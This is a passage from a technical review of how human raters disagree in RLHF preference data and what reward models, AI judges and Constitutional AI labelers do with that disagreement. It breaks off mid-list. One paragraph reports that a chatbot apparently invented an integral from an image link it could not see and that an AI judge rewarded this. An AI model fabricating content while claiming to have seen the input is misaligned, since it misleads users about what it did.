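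Stiennon and colleagues wanted raters to judge summaries as they did. New raters had to reach a minimum level of agreement with the researchers, who later fired the lowest-performing ones. Yet the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on a set of comparisons where raters agreed with them 77% of the time. After discussing comparisons, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The reward model became less accurate when the researchers removed labels that raters had been unsure about from the training data, and it did not improve when they left out raters with poorer agreement.

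Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a similar method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they agreed with the researchers in a screening test. A contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons from the same person. Most comparisons had only one rater, "for cost reasons". Contractors also skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, so some of the most ambiguous prompts received no label.

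The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made the first group more uniform. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on labels from the rest. The models predicted the new contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on, so most of what they learned was common to the group. But the group consisted mainly of English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, so its labels could not show wider differences of opinion.

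Ouyang and colleagues wrote that collecting several labels per example, rather than one, could help identify where contractors disagree and where a single model is therefore unlikely to suit all of them. They also doubted that the average preference is always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose which workers to keep based on how varied and sophisticated the workers' conversations were, not on agreement. Each worker chatted with the model and picked one of two replies at every turn, so the person judging a reply had also asked for it. At the time of the selection, roughly 20 people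 had produced about 80% of the data.

Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of these comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 72% for summaries, which measures agreement between raters. They also suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The researchers dropped comparisons where the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally.

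Their calibration test is the best evidence that reward models retained some of the disagreement among raters. They grouped test pairs by the gap between the two replies' scores and checked how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring reply. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels, the results closely followed the Bradley–Terry curve, which predicts that people choose the higher-scoring reply 60% of the time when the gap is 0.41. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels was slightly underconfident.

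Calibration, however, describes groups of pairs. Among pairs with a gap of 0.41, people might split 60/40 on every pair, or they might all prefer the higher-scoring reply on 60% of the pairs and the lower-scoring reply on the other 40%. With one label per pair, both cases produce the same curve. A small gap can therefore mean that people are divided, or that the reward model can't reliably predict which reply they prefer.

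### Strength of preference and uncertain reward models

Disagreement among raters is different from the strength of one rater's preference, though the two are easy to confuse. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons by asking raters to write a prompt, choose between two answers and say how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". This scale recorded how strongly each rater preferred an answer, but raters with strong preferences can still disagree about which answer is better.

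Raters tend to agree more when their preferences are stronger. Meta found that agreement was higher when the two answers were more distinct. Its helpfulness reward model matched the rater's choice on 81% of the "significantly better" pairs in the helpfulness test set, but on only 55% in the weakest preference category.

Meta used the strength ratings in training to require a larger score gap for stronger preferences. It subtracted a margin from the gap before applying the formula, so the gap no longer corresponds to the share of people who prefer an answer. Suppose people split 60/40 and everyone states a preference strong enough for a margin of 1. The gap with the lowest loss is then 0.73 instead of 0.41, and the ordinary formula would convert it to a share of 68%. Meta also excluded safety comparisons where the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people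 would prefer safer answers.

For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which raters had marked one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Raters agree less on close pairs, so this rule probably removed many comparisons that would have divided people, even though agreement was not a criterion.

Disagreement between reward models has yet another cause. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on random samples of the same labels, then asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions varied most. Such variation is a sign that there are too few labels to determine the scores. If thousands of people judged a pair and split evenly, every model would learn to predict 50%, so the models would agree even though people were as divided as possible. The method was also a crude way to choose questions,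 and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

### HelpSteer2 and the removal of split ratings

By 2024, at least one public project was collecting several ratings of every answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which three people first scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the answer. The average was 3.41 raters per answer, which implies that about a fifth of the answers needed the extra two.

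Wang and colleagues then kept only the three ratings that were closest together. Suppose the first three raters give an answer 0, 1 and 4, and the two extra raters give it 3 and 4. The dataset keeps 3, 4 and 4 and drops the ratings from the two people who found the answer poor. The labeling company also removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped both answers to a prompt if the remaining ratings of either one differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In all, the released dataset leaves out about half of the ratings.

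Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes larger differences more, rose from 0.465 initially to 0.706 after the earlier steps and 0.791 after the last filter. Some of the increase reflects better instructions, such as guidance on how to rate an answer when the prompt is unclear. Discarding the most distant ratings also raises agreement automatically, whatever the raters think, and the three figures don't separate the two effects.

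Wang and colleagues found in early tests that agreement was crucial for training. They acknowledged that ratings can differ because of personal preference, and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data. A reward model trained on the resulting 10,000 or so pairs scored 92.0%, the highest at the time, on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two answers. Because RewardBench counts one answer in every pair as correct, it can't measure what a reward model has lost on questions that divide people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) later reanalyzed disagreement in HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref.

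### What a reward model learns when raters differ

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. In its hypothetical example, the developer of a college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

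Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant and 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it then gains users 1.2 units on average. But comparisons record only which answer people prefer, not how much it matters to them, so the reward model scores the answer without the grant higher, by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. That gap correctly reflects the 80/20 split, but the scores don't identify the 20% or measure how much they lose when the answer omits the grant.

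With more than two answers, the reward model may not favor the one that most people like best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and an equal chance of comparing any two answers, it ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, so it averages 60%. Answer B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70%. The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of people like A best. The gap of 0.41 for a 60/40 split is exact for an isolated pair, but three scores can't always reproduce the splits on three pairs.

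This method of counting also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value of an answer from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings avoid part of the problem. A model fitted to ratings by least squares, such as the HelpSteer2 reward model, learns the average rating, so a minority with strong views has more influence than it would in a simple vote. But a scale from 0 to 4 limits how strongly raters can express a view, and the model still reduces their several ratings to one number.

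Hidden context also includes the standard a rater applies. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement about which answer is better therefore seems to come from how people weigh helpfulness against safety.

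Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on Anthropic's data, where half the labels compare helpfulness and half compare harmlessness, and they didn't tell the model which were which. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on helpfulness labels, 77% on harmlessness labels and only 53% on the two combined. The lower share allowed the method to detect that the combined labels mixed two standards.

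They also tried ranking answers by the bottom of the predicted range, so that an answer scored well only if it did well by both standards. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best version of the cautious ranking did so 13% of the time, but was 2 points less accurate than the ordinary model on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The hidden context in this experiment was the question that raters had answered, so it did not test whether the method can find groups of people who answer the same question differently.

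Even if the reward scores preserve a split among raters, the next stage of training largely removes it. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizer to maximize the reward score minus a penalty, weighted by 0.05, for departing from the original model. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 0.41, which corresponds to 60% of raters preferring A. The optimal model under this objective writes A with odds of 1.5 to the power of 1/0.05, or about 3,300 to 1. Actual training stops short of that optimum, but it still rewards the model for giving the majority's answer almost every time, not 60% of the time.

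### Whether split comparisons are useful for training

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how agreement among raters affects a reward model trained on their comparisons. They used the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, keeping only those judged by more than one person. A few had many judges. For example, 22 people split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip, while all 22 judges of another comparison chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

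Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest rater agreement, one with the lowest, one covering the range of agreement in the original data, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate one. The same two sets ranked first and last when they used the reward models to train a small summarizer and measured how closely its summaries matched human-written ones.

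They attribute this to the difference in quality between the summaries. People agree when one summary is obviously worse, and a reward model trained only on such cases may learn superficial signs of quality. Expert ratings of other summaries partly support this. The mixed-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation with the expert ratings of 0.54 for coherence and 0.74 for relevance, compared with 0.35 and 0.51 for the high-agreement model. But the high-agreement model did much better on factual consistency, at 0.75 against 0.35, so obvious cases may be the best way to teach a model to detect false statements.

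The experiment is evidence against keeping only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. It is weaker evidence for deliberately including a range of agreement levels, since the random set had a similar mix and also did well. The test comparisons were random too, which may have favored the sets that resembled them. The reward models did not learn about divided opinion itself, because the loss function requires a preferred summary in every comparison. An 11-to-11 vote doesn't provide one, which may partly explain why the low-agreement set worked so badly.

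### Quality control and missing records

Developers in these projects mainly used disagreement to manage quality, by deciding whom to hire, whose work to reject and which instructions to rewrite. Stiennon and colleagues showed raters the cases they had disagreed on so that the raters could improve. The researchers also chose between reward models by testing them only on labels they expected to match their own judgment at least 80% of the time, which favored models that did well on clear cases. Wang and colleagues used disagreement to decide where to pay for extra raters, but then discarded the ratings that differed most. None of these uses gave the reward model a signal that people were divided about a particular answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues did treat conflicting labels as information when they tried to learn a range of scores, but this was a research experiment on data that Anthropic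 had already collected.

In such pipelines, an AI labeler could therefore remove mostly the variation between people across similar comparisons. If one model labels all 1,000 similar pairs described earlier and applies the same standard each time, it may give 1,000 matching labels where people would have split 600 to 400. The reward gap could then grow past 0.41. Later in 2022, Anthropic began replacing human harmlessness labels with a model's in Constitutional AI.

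Public records are too incomplete to show how much human raters disagreed before AI labelers were introduced. Developers of commercial models often don't disclose even basic facts about their preference data, a complaint Wang and colleagues made about Llama 3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) find in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets researchers can analyze typically include the prompt, the two answers and the choice. They don't reliably include rater identifiers, so researchers often can't check whether the same people were consistently in the minority. They also usually omit working conditions, such as how long a rater had been at work and what they had just read. Without this information, researchers can't tell a lasting difference of opinion from the effects of a tiring or distressing shift.

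## Why raters disagree about chatbot answers, and what reward models learn from it

Without individual ratings, researchers could rarely check why people disagreed about chatbot answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues analyze the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. With help from the datasets' creators, they also published these ratings, including the ones that the original HelpSteer2 release had left out.

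MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, rated by 189 people recruited through Prolific. Four of them compared each pair, and each either called it a tie or said which answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, rated by about 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States. Three to five of them rated each pair, but they scored the two answers separately. Zhang and colleagues subtracted these scores to get preferences, counting a difference of 1 point as slight and 2 or more as significant. All the raters in both datasets were fluent in English, so the ratings probably understate how much chatbot users differ worldwide.

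A pair has diverging preferences if its raters preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalize larger disagreements more, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

These percentages depend on how many people rate each pair. If every pair divided the population 80 to 20, three raters would include someone from each side 48% of the time, four raters 59% and ten raters 89%. The 39% is the share of pairs on which four people happened to split, and more raters would have found more splits. The percentages also depend on which preferences are counted and what raters are asked. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref and found opposite choices on 46% of pairs when slight preferences were counted too. When asked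 which answer was less harmful, all the raters of a pair gave the same response 87% of the time, probably because most of the prompts raise no safety issue.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out what the raters had disagreed about, and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

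| Cause | What differs between the answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Each follows a different valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of paragraphs, lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Technical depth and assumed knowledge | 10% | 10% |
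| Safety | Whether to decline for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or invented content | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref prompt, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed factors such as style and personal preference in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Which is better depends on how much the reader wanted to read. A HelpSteer2 prompt consisted only of "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a kind of database). In one answer, the model described itself in the first person as robust and scalable. In the other, it displayed a database command prompt for the user to type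 into. The user could have meant either, and a longer prompt would have made clear which.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste or unclear prompts, and that factors such as length, complexity and interpretation influence over 75% of it. Their classification supports this only in part, because they inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters. They also classified only diverging pairs. Pairs that raters agree on often differ in length too, so the 38% for verbosity doesn't show that length caused those disagreements. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the chatbot's answers, such as two answers to a number theory question that each recommended an algorithm for a different problem. No category covers raters who misread an answer or clicked carelessly, since nobody can see that from the text.

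### How standard reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models can distinguish pairs of answers that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed on. They trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on about 500 new pairs from each dataset. One version was trained on the majority label for each pair, and another on every rater's label. The table gives the average probability that the MultiPref models assigned to the answer they scored higher.

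| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| No rater rejects the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Raters diverge | 80% | 66% |
| Raters diverge, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |

Training on every label lowered the model's confidence by about 12 points on agreed pairs and by 13 or 14 points on diverging ones. The model had evidently learned that people often disagree, but not on which pairs. A probability of 66% is sensible for a pair that splits raters 3 to 1 or 2 to 2, but the model gave nearly the same probability to pairs on which the raters agreed. The results for HelpSteer2 were similar, with 75% for agreed pairs and 72% for diverging ones after training on majority labels.

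Confidence did fall on ties, so a small gap between two scores suggests that most people would find the answers about equally good, not that people are divided. A single score can express how good an answer is on average, but not that half the raters love it and half dislike it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured detection with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more likely to divide people than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When they used a small reward gap as the sign of division, the Bradley–Terry models scored 0.458 on MultiPref after training on majority labels and 0.438 after training on every label. On HelpSteer2 the corresponding scores were 0.482 and 0.489. With test sets of this size, the standard error is roughly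 0.03 to 0.04, so most of these results are indistinguishable from guessing.

### Rewards with a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues instead propose a reward model that gives each answer a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much raters' opinions of the answer vary. They train it in four steps.

1. The model treats each answer's reward as a bell curve with its own μ and σ.
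2. For answers A and B, it computes a bell curve for the difference in reward. The mean of this curve is μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>, and its variance is σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>. The correlation ρ is higher when more raters called the pair a tie, because a person who likes one of two similar answers will usually like the other.
3. Fixed cut-offs divide the curve into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and 1.5 or more is a significant one, with the same cut-offs in reverse for B. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of raters who give that label.
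4. Training adjusts the model until the predicted shares come close to the actual ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard penalty for the mismatch between two distributions.

Suppose A's mean reward is 1 point higher than B's. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of raters will prefer A, 16% will call it a tie and almost nobody will prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 57% for A, 13% for a tie and 31% for B. An ordinary reward model would have to represent the second case by moving the two scores closer together, which would make the answers look similar.

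To detect divided pairs, Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap between the two means, and treat a low result as a sign of division. This raised the AUROC on MultiPref to 0.615, from 0.458 for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. Accuracy at predicting individual raters' choices barely changed (66.4% compared with 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, the AUROC was 0.582. A different model, which predicted the share of raters who would give each of the five scores, reached 0.648 there but was about 2 points less accurate than Bradley–Terry.

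The improvement shows that some disagreement can be predicted from the text of the answers, which would not be possible if it came only from rater mistakes spread evenly across all pairs. But an AUROC of 0.615 is still weak. The detector ranks a pair that raters agreed on as more divided than a pair they diverged on 38% of the time, so a developer who used it to find contested comparisons would get many false alarms.

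Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that choices between A and B can't determine the variance by themselves. If a model doubles every mean and standard deviation, it predicts the same choices as before. The fixed cut-offs in step 3 remove this ambiguity, because the doubled model would predict more significant preferences. This may be one reason the model did better than the earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences and had an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref.

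Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding two coarse labels for each answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. If 84% of judgments put an answer above 0 and 50% above 1, the bell curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2. In their experiments, however, the extra labels came from another reward model or an AI judge. The method improved accuracy on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks have only one preferred answer per pair, so they can't be used to test whether the estimated variance matches the variety of human opinion.

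A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent two groups of raters who give an answer opposite scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* addresses this with a model that generates many possible scores for an answer without assuming a shape for their distribution. On HelpSteer2, the model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that people had rated both low and high for helpfulness, but also for 38% of the answers whose human ratings differed by no more than 1 point. The clusters are therefore a rough guide to human disagreement at best.

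### What an AI judge does with divided pairs

AI judges can declare a tie, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge does so when people are divided. They used the prompt from Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark in which a language model compares two answers. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the diverging pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones, so disagreement among raters did not lead it to declare more ties. It did declare more ties when the answers were similar, picking a winner in only 42.6% of the pairs that most raters called a tie. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often in the diverging pairs (57.3%) than in the agreed ones (64.6%).

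When three of four raters prefer the same answer, a judge that aims to report the majority's choice should pick that answer. Zhang and colleagues would rather have the judge declare a tie, but that would give two excellent answers the same label as two answers that people argue about. A developer couldn't learn from either verdict that one rater in four disagreed.

The judge's choices also follow a pattern, which affects developers with a consistent policy for contested requests. Among diverging pairs with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the judge preferred the answer that complied over the one that refused 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both answers refused, it usually preferred the one that suggested professional help (77%) or offered another solution (74%). Answers that flatly stated they couldn't comply lost 71% of the time. These percentages probably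 rest on a few dozen comparisons each. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the human votes divided on the same pairs, so the judge may simply have chosen the answers most raters preferred.

The unclear requests came from CocoNot, a benchmark of requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out. The judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked what the user meant. A chatbot that asks before it answers would therefore score worse, even if many users prefer to be asked.

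Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same problem in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge on prompts from real users. They ran their model of the five helpfulness scores on answers from the five top-ranked chatbots and ranked the prompts by the predicted chance that people would give those answers extreme scores. Of the top 50 prompts, some chatbots complied with 21 while others refused them, and eight were unclear. The judge preferred the complying answer in all 21 cases. A chatbot asked for clarification on six of the unclear prompts, and its answer lost on five of them.

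One of the most divisive prompts linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution by three methods. GPT-4-Turbo said it couldn't view images and asked the user to type out the integral, and the judge gave it 3 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and solved an integral, and the judge gave it 8. Claude probably received only the link and invented the integral. If so, the judge rewarded a fabrication, which is a different problem from ignoring a difference of opinion.

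Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive prompts from such benchmarks or scoring them separately. Separate scoring is better, because without these prompts the benchmarks would not test how a chatbot handles requests on which users differ. New human ratings would also make the audit more convincing. The ranking came from a model whose AUROC was 0.648 on the kind of data it was trained on, and no raters confirmed that people disagree over these 50 prompts.

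### Whether the labels express stable preferences

All of this treats a rater's label as evidence of what the rater prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels aren't. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

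- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a misreading of it.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes and stays fairly stable.

A developer who finds that two groups of raters have stable, opposite preferences might train a chatbot to adapt to each group. But if the raters disagreed because they had no preference, the chatbot would be adapting to noise.

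Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who had scored near-identical material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the scores differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases, although some of those prompts differed in meaning. The researchers also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent in 56% of cases. That figure gives raters with very few repeated items the same weight as the others, even though their individual rates are unreliable, so the 20% is a better estimate of how often scores changed.

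In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and answer were identical each time. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 57% figure can't be applied to preference labels in general, because the sample included only cases in which the score had changed by at least 15 points, and the classification depended largely on whether the researchers thought the content gave people anything to have an opinion about.

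Rewording had a similar effect in PluriHarms. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate the same controls while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. But most scores changed little, with 71% differing by no more than 15 points.

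Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Part of this gap could come from how consistency is measured, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Excluding the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, and it removed mostly raters who saw less harm. A developer who did this to clean up the data could suppress the more permissive view, which is the kind of loss that majority vote already causes. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

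### Shifts in the rater's state

Labels might also change with the rater's condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to distressing material or stressful working conditions shifts what raters prefer, for example toward answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If strain affected each rater differently, it would add noise that large samples average out, but collecting more labels doesn't help if strain pushes many raters in the same direction.

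Suppose raters under strain produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warmer of two answers. The overall share choosing that answer then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward gap between the answers. With the penalty weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, an optimally trained chatbot's odds of giving the warmer answer rather than the other would be multiplied by about 11. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20% and the 15 points as illustrations, so the calculation shows only that a small shared shift could matter.

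Raters could also agree because their judgment has shifted in the same way. If everyone on a team is exhausted by the same material, their labels may match each other but differ from the ones they would give when rested. Checks that look for disagreement would miss this.

There is no direct evidence yet that exposure to distressing content leads raters to favor unconditional support in preference labeling. Strain on workers is documented mainly in content moderation and safety labeling, which often use the same contractors and similar working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the preference for unconditional support should grow with a rater's exposure, and that its effect on chatbots should be strongest for prompts about distress and close to zero for neutral questions. If labels stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, instructions and models, that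 would count against the hypothesis. Outside researchers can examine the chatbots, but they would need company records to test how exposure affects raters.

### Items, raters and the wording of the task

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to separate the effects of the items, the raters and the task. They recruited 33 graduate students to judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, with two students judging each pair. The students judged the same pairs in two ways at different times. In one task they scored single answers from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose between two answers or said that neither was better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

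Two students who compared the same answers directly gave the same verdict 59% of the time. A student's direct comparison matched the preference implied by that student's own scores 60% of the time. Students therefore agreed with themselves across the two tasks about as often as they agreed with each other on direct comparisons. The difference is larger when measured by kappa, which was 0.50 for the same student and 0.40 for two students.

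In many of these mismatches, one of the two judgments was "no preference". Students completely reversed their own preference between scoring and choosing, from A to B or from B to A, in 12% of cases. When two students compared the same answers directly, they preferred opposite answers in 19% of cases. If people would reverse themselves 12% of the time even without a change of task, this inconsistency could account for more than half of the reversals between people. That is probably an overestimate, because scoring and choosing may draw attention to different qualities.

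Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in themselves, because the students disagreed about different pairs in each task. The correlation between disagreement in the two tasks was only 0.2. But two raters are too few to show whether a pair is ambiguous. Suppose half the pairs divide people evenly, everyone agrees on the rest, and the students judge each divided pair afresh every time. The correlation would be only 0.33, even though half the pairs are as ambiguous as possible. If every student had fixed opinions that didn't depend on the task, the same two students would disagree about the same pairs in both tasks, and the correlation would be close to 1. The low correlation is therefore better evidence that the students' judgments changed than that the pairs were clear. ChaosNLI, which used much larger crowds, found that splits over sentences were repeatable.

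They also derived preferences from small language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, by checking which answer each model assigned a higher probability. These models mostly agreed with each other more than the students did, and the answer pairs they disagreed on barely overlapped with those that divided the students. These results don't show whether larger models can predict human splits when asked.

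### What repeat ratings would settle

Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 60 choose A. Perhaps 60 of them reliably prefer A and 40 reliably prefer B, or perhaps all 100 are wavering, with a 60% chance of choosing A each time they are asked. Asking everyone a second time would separate the two cases. In the first, everyone would repeat their choice, while in the second only about 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) would.

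When preferences are stable, an AI labeler that always chooses A overrules the 40 people who prefer the other answer. When everyone is wavering, it overrules no settled opinion but still hides how close the two answers are.

Real results will usually fall between these extremes. Lasting differences between people account for (s − b)/(1 − b) of the variance, where s is the share of people who repeat their choice and b is the chance that two different people agree. If 80% repeat their choice and the split is 60/40, b is 0.52 and lasting differences account for (0.80 − 0.52)/0.48, or 58%, of the variance. The rest comes from people changing their answers.

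MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several raters per item but no planned repeats by the same person, so they can't provide s. The closest evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had first rated one answer only slightly better. The figure is imprecise because there were so few people and comparisons. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

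Raters may remember what they chose if they repeat a comparison too soon. If both ratings come at the end of a long shift, they will agree even if tiredness influenced both, so testing the rater-state hypothesis requires repeats under different conditions. Swapping the order of the answers or rewording the prompt would reveal choices that depend on presentation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeats can't detect differences in how people understand the question. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean comforting, and only asking them what they meant would show why they disagree.

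Developers can afford to repeat comparisons because they need only a small sample. If about 70% of choices stay the same, 300 repeated comparisons spread over enough raters would estimate that rate with a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points.

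## How an AI labeler replaces a pool of raters in Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Repeat ratings are possible only where people do the rating. In late 2022, Anthropic researchers trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels of harm (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, *Constitutional AI*, 2022). They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had a language model use it to choose the less harmful of two answers. Other researchers soon used AI labels for summaries, helpfulness and general chatbot answers.

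### One comparison in Constitutional AI

In one of the examples that Bai and colleagues wrote for the AI labeler, a parent asks what to do about a daughter who got into a fight at school and is hiding in her room. Answer A offers to help and asks to hear more, while answer B asks how old the daughter is. Most of the real prompts were attempts to provoke harmful answers, but a comparison like this would go through the same steps.

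1. The chatbot in training writes two answers to the prompt.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks which answer is less harmful and more like what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.
3. The AI labeler receives the conversation, the principle and the two answers as a multiple-choice question, after a few worked examples of the task.
4. The program reads the probabilities that the labeler assigns to "A" and "B" as the next piece of text, and rescales them to add up to 100%.
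5. The result becomes a soft label for training the reward model.

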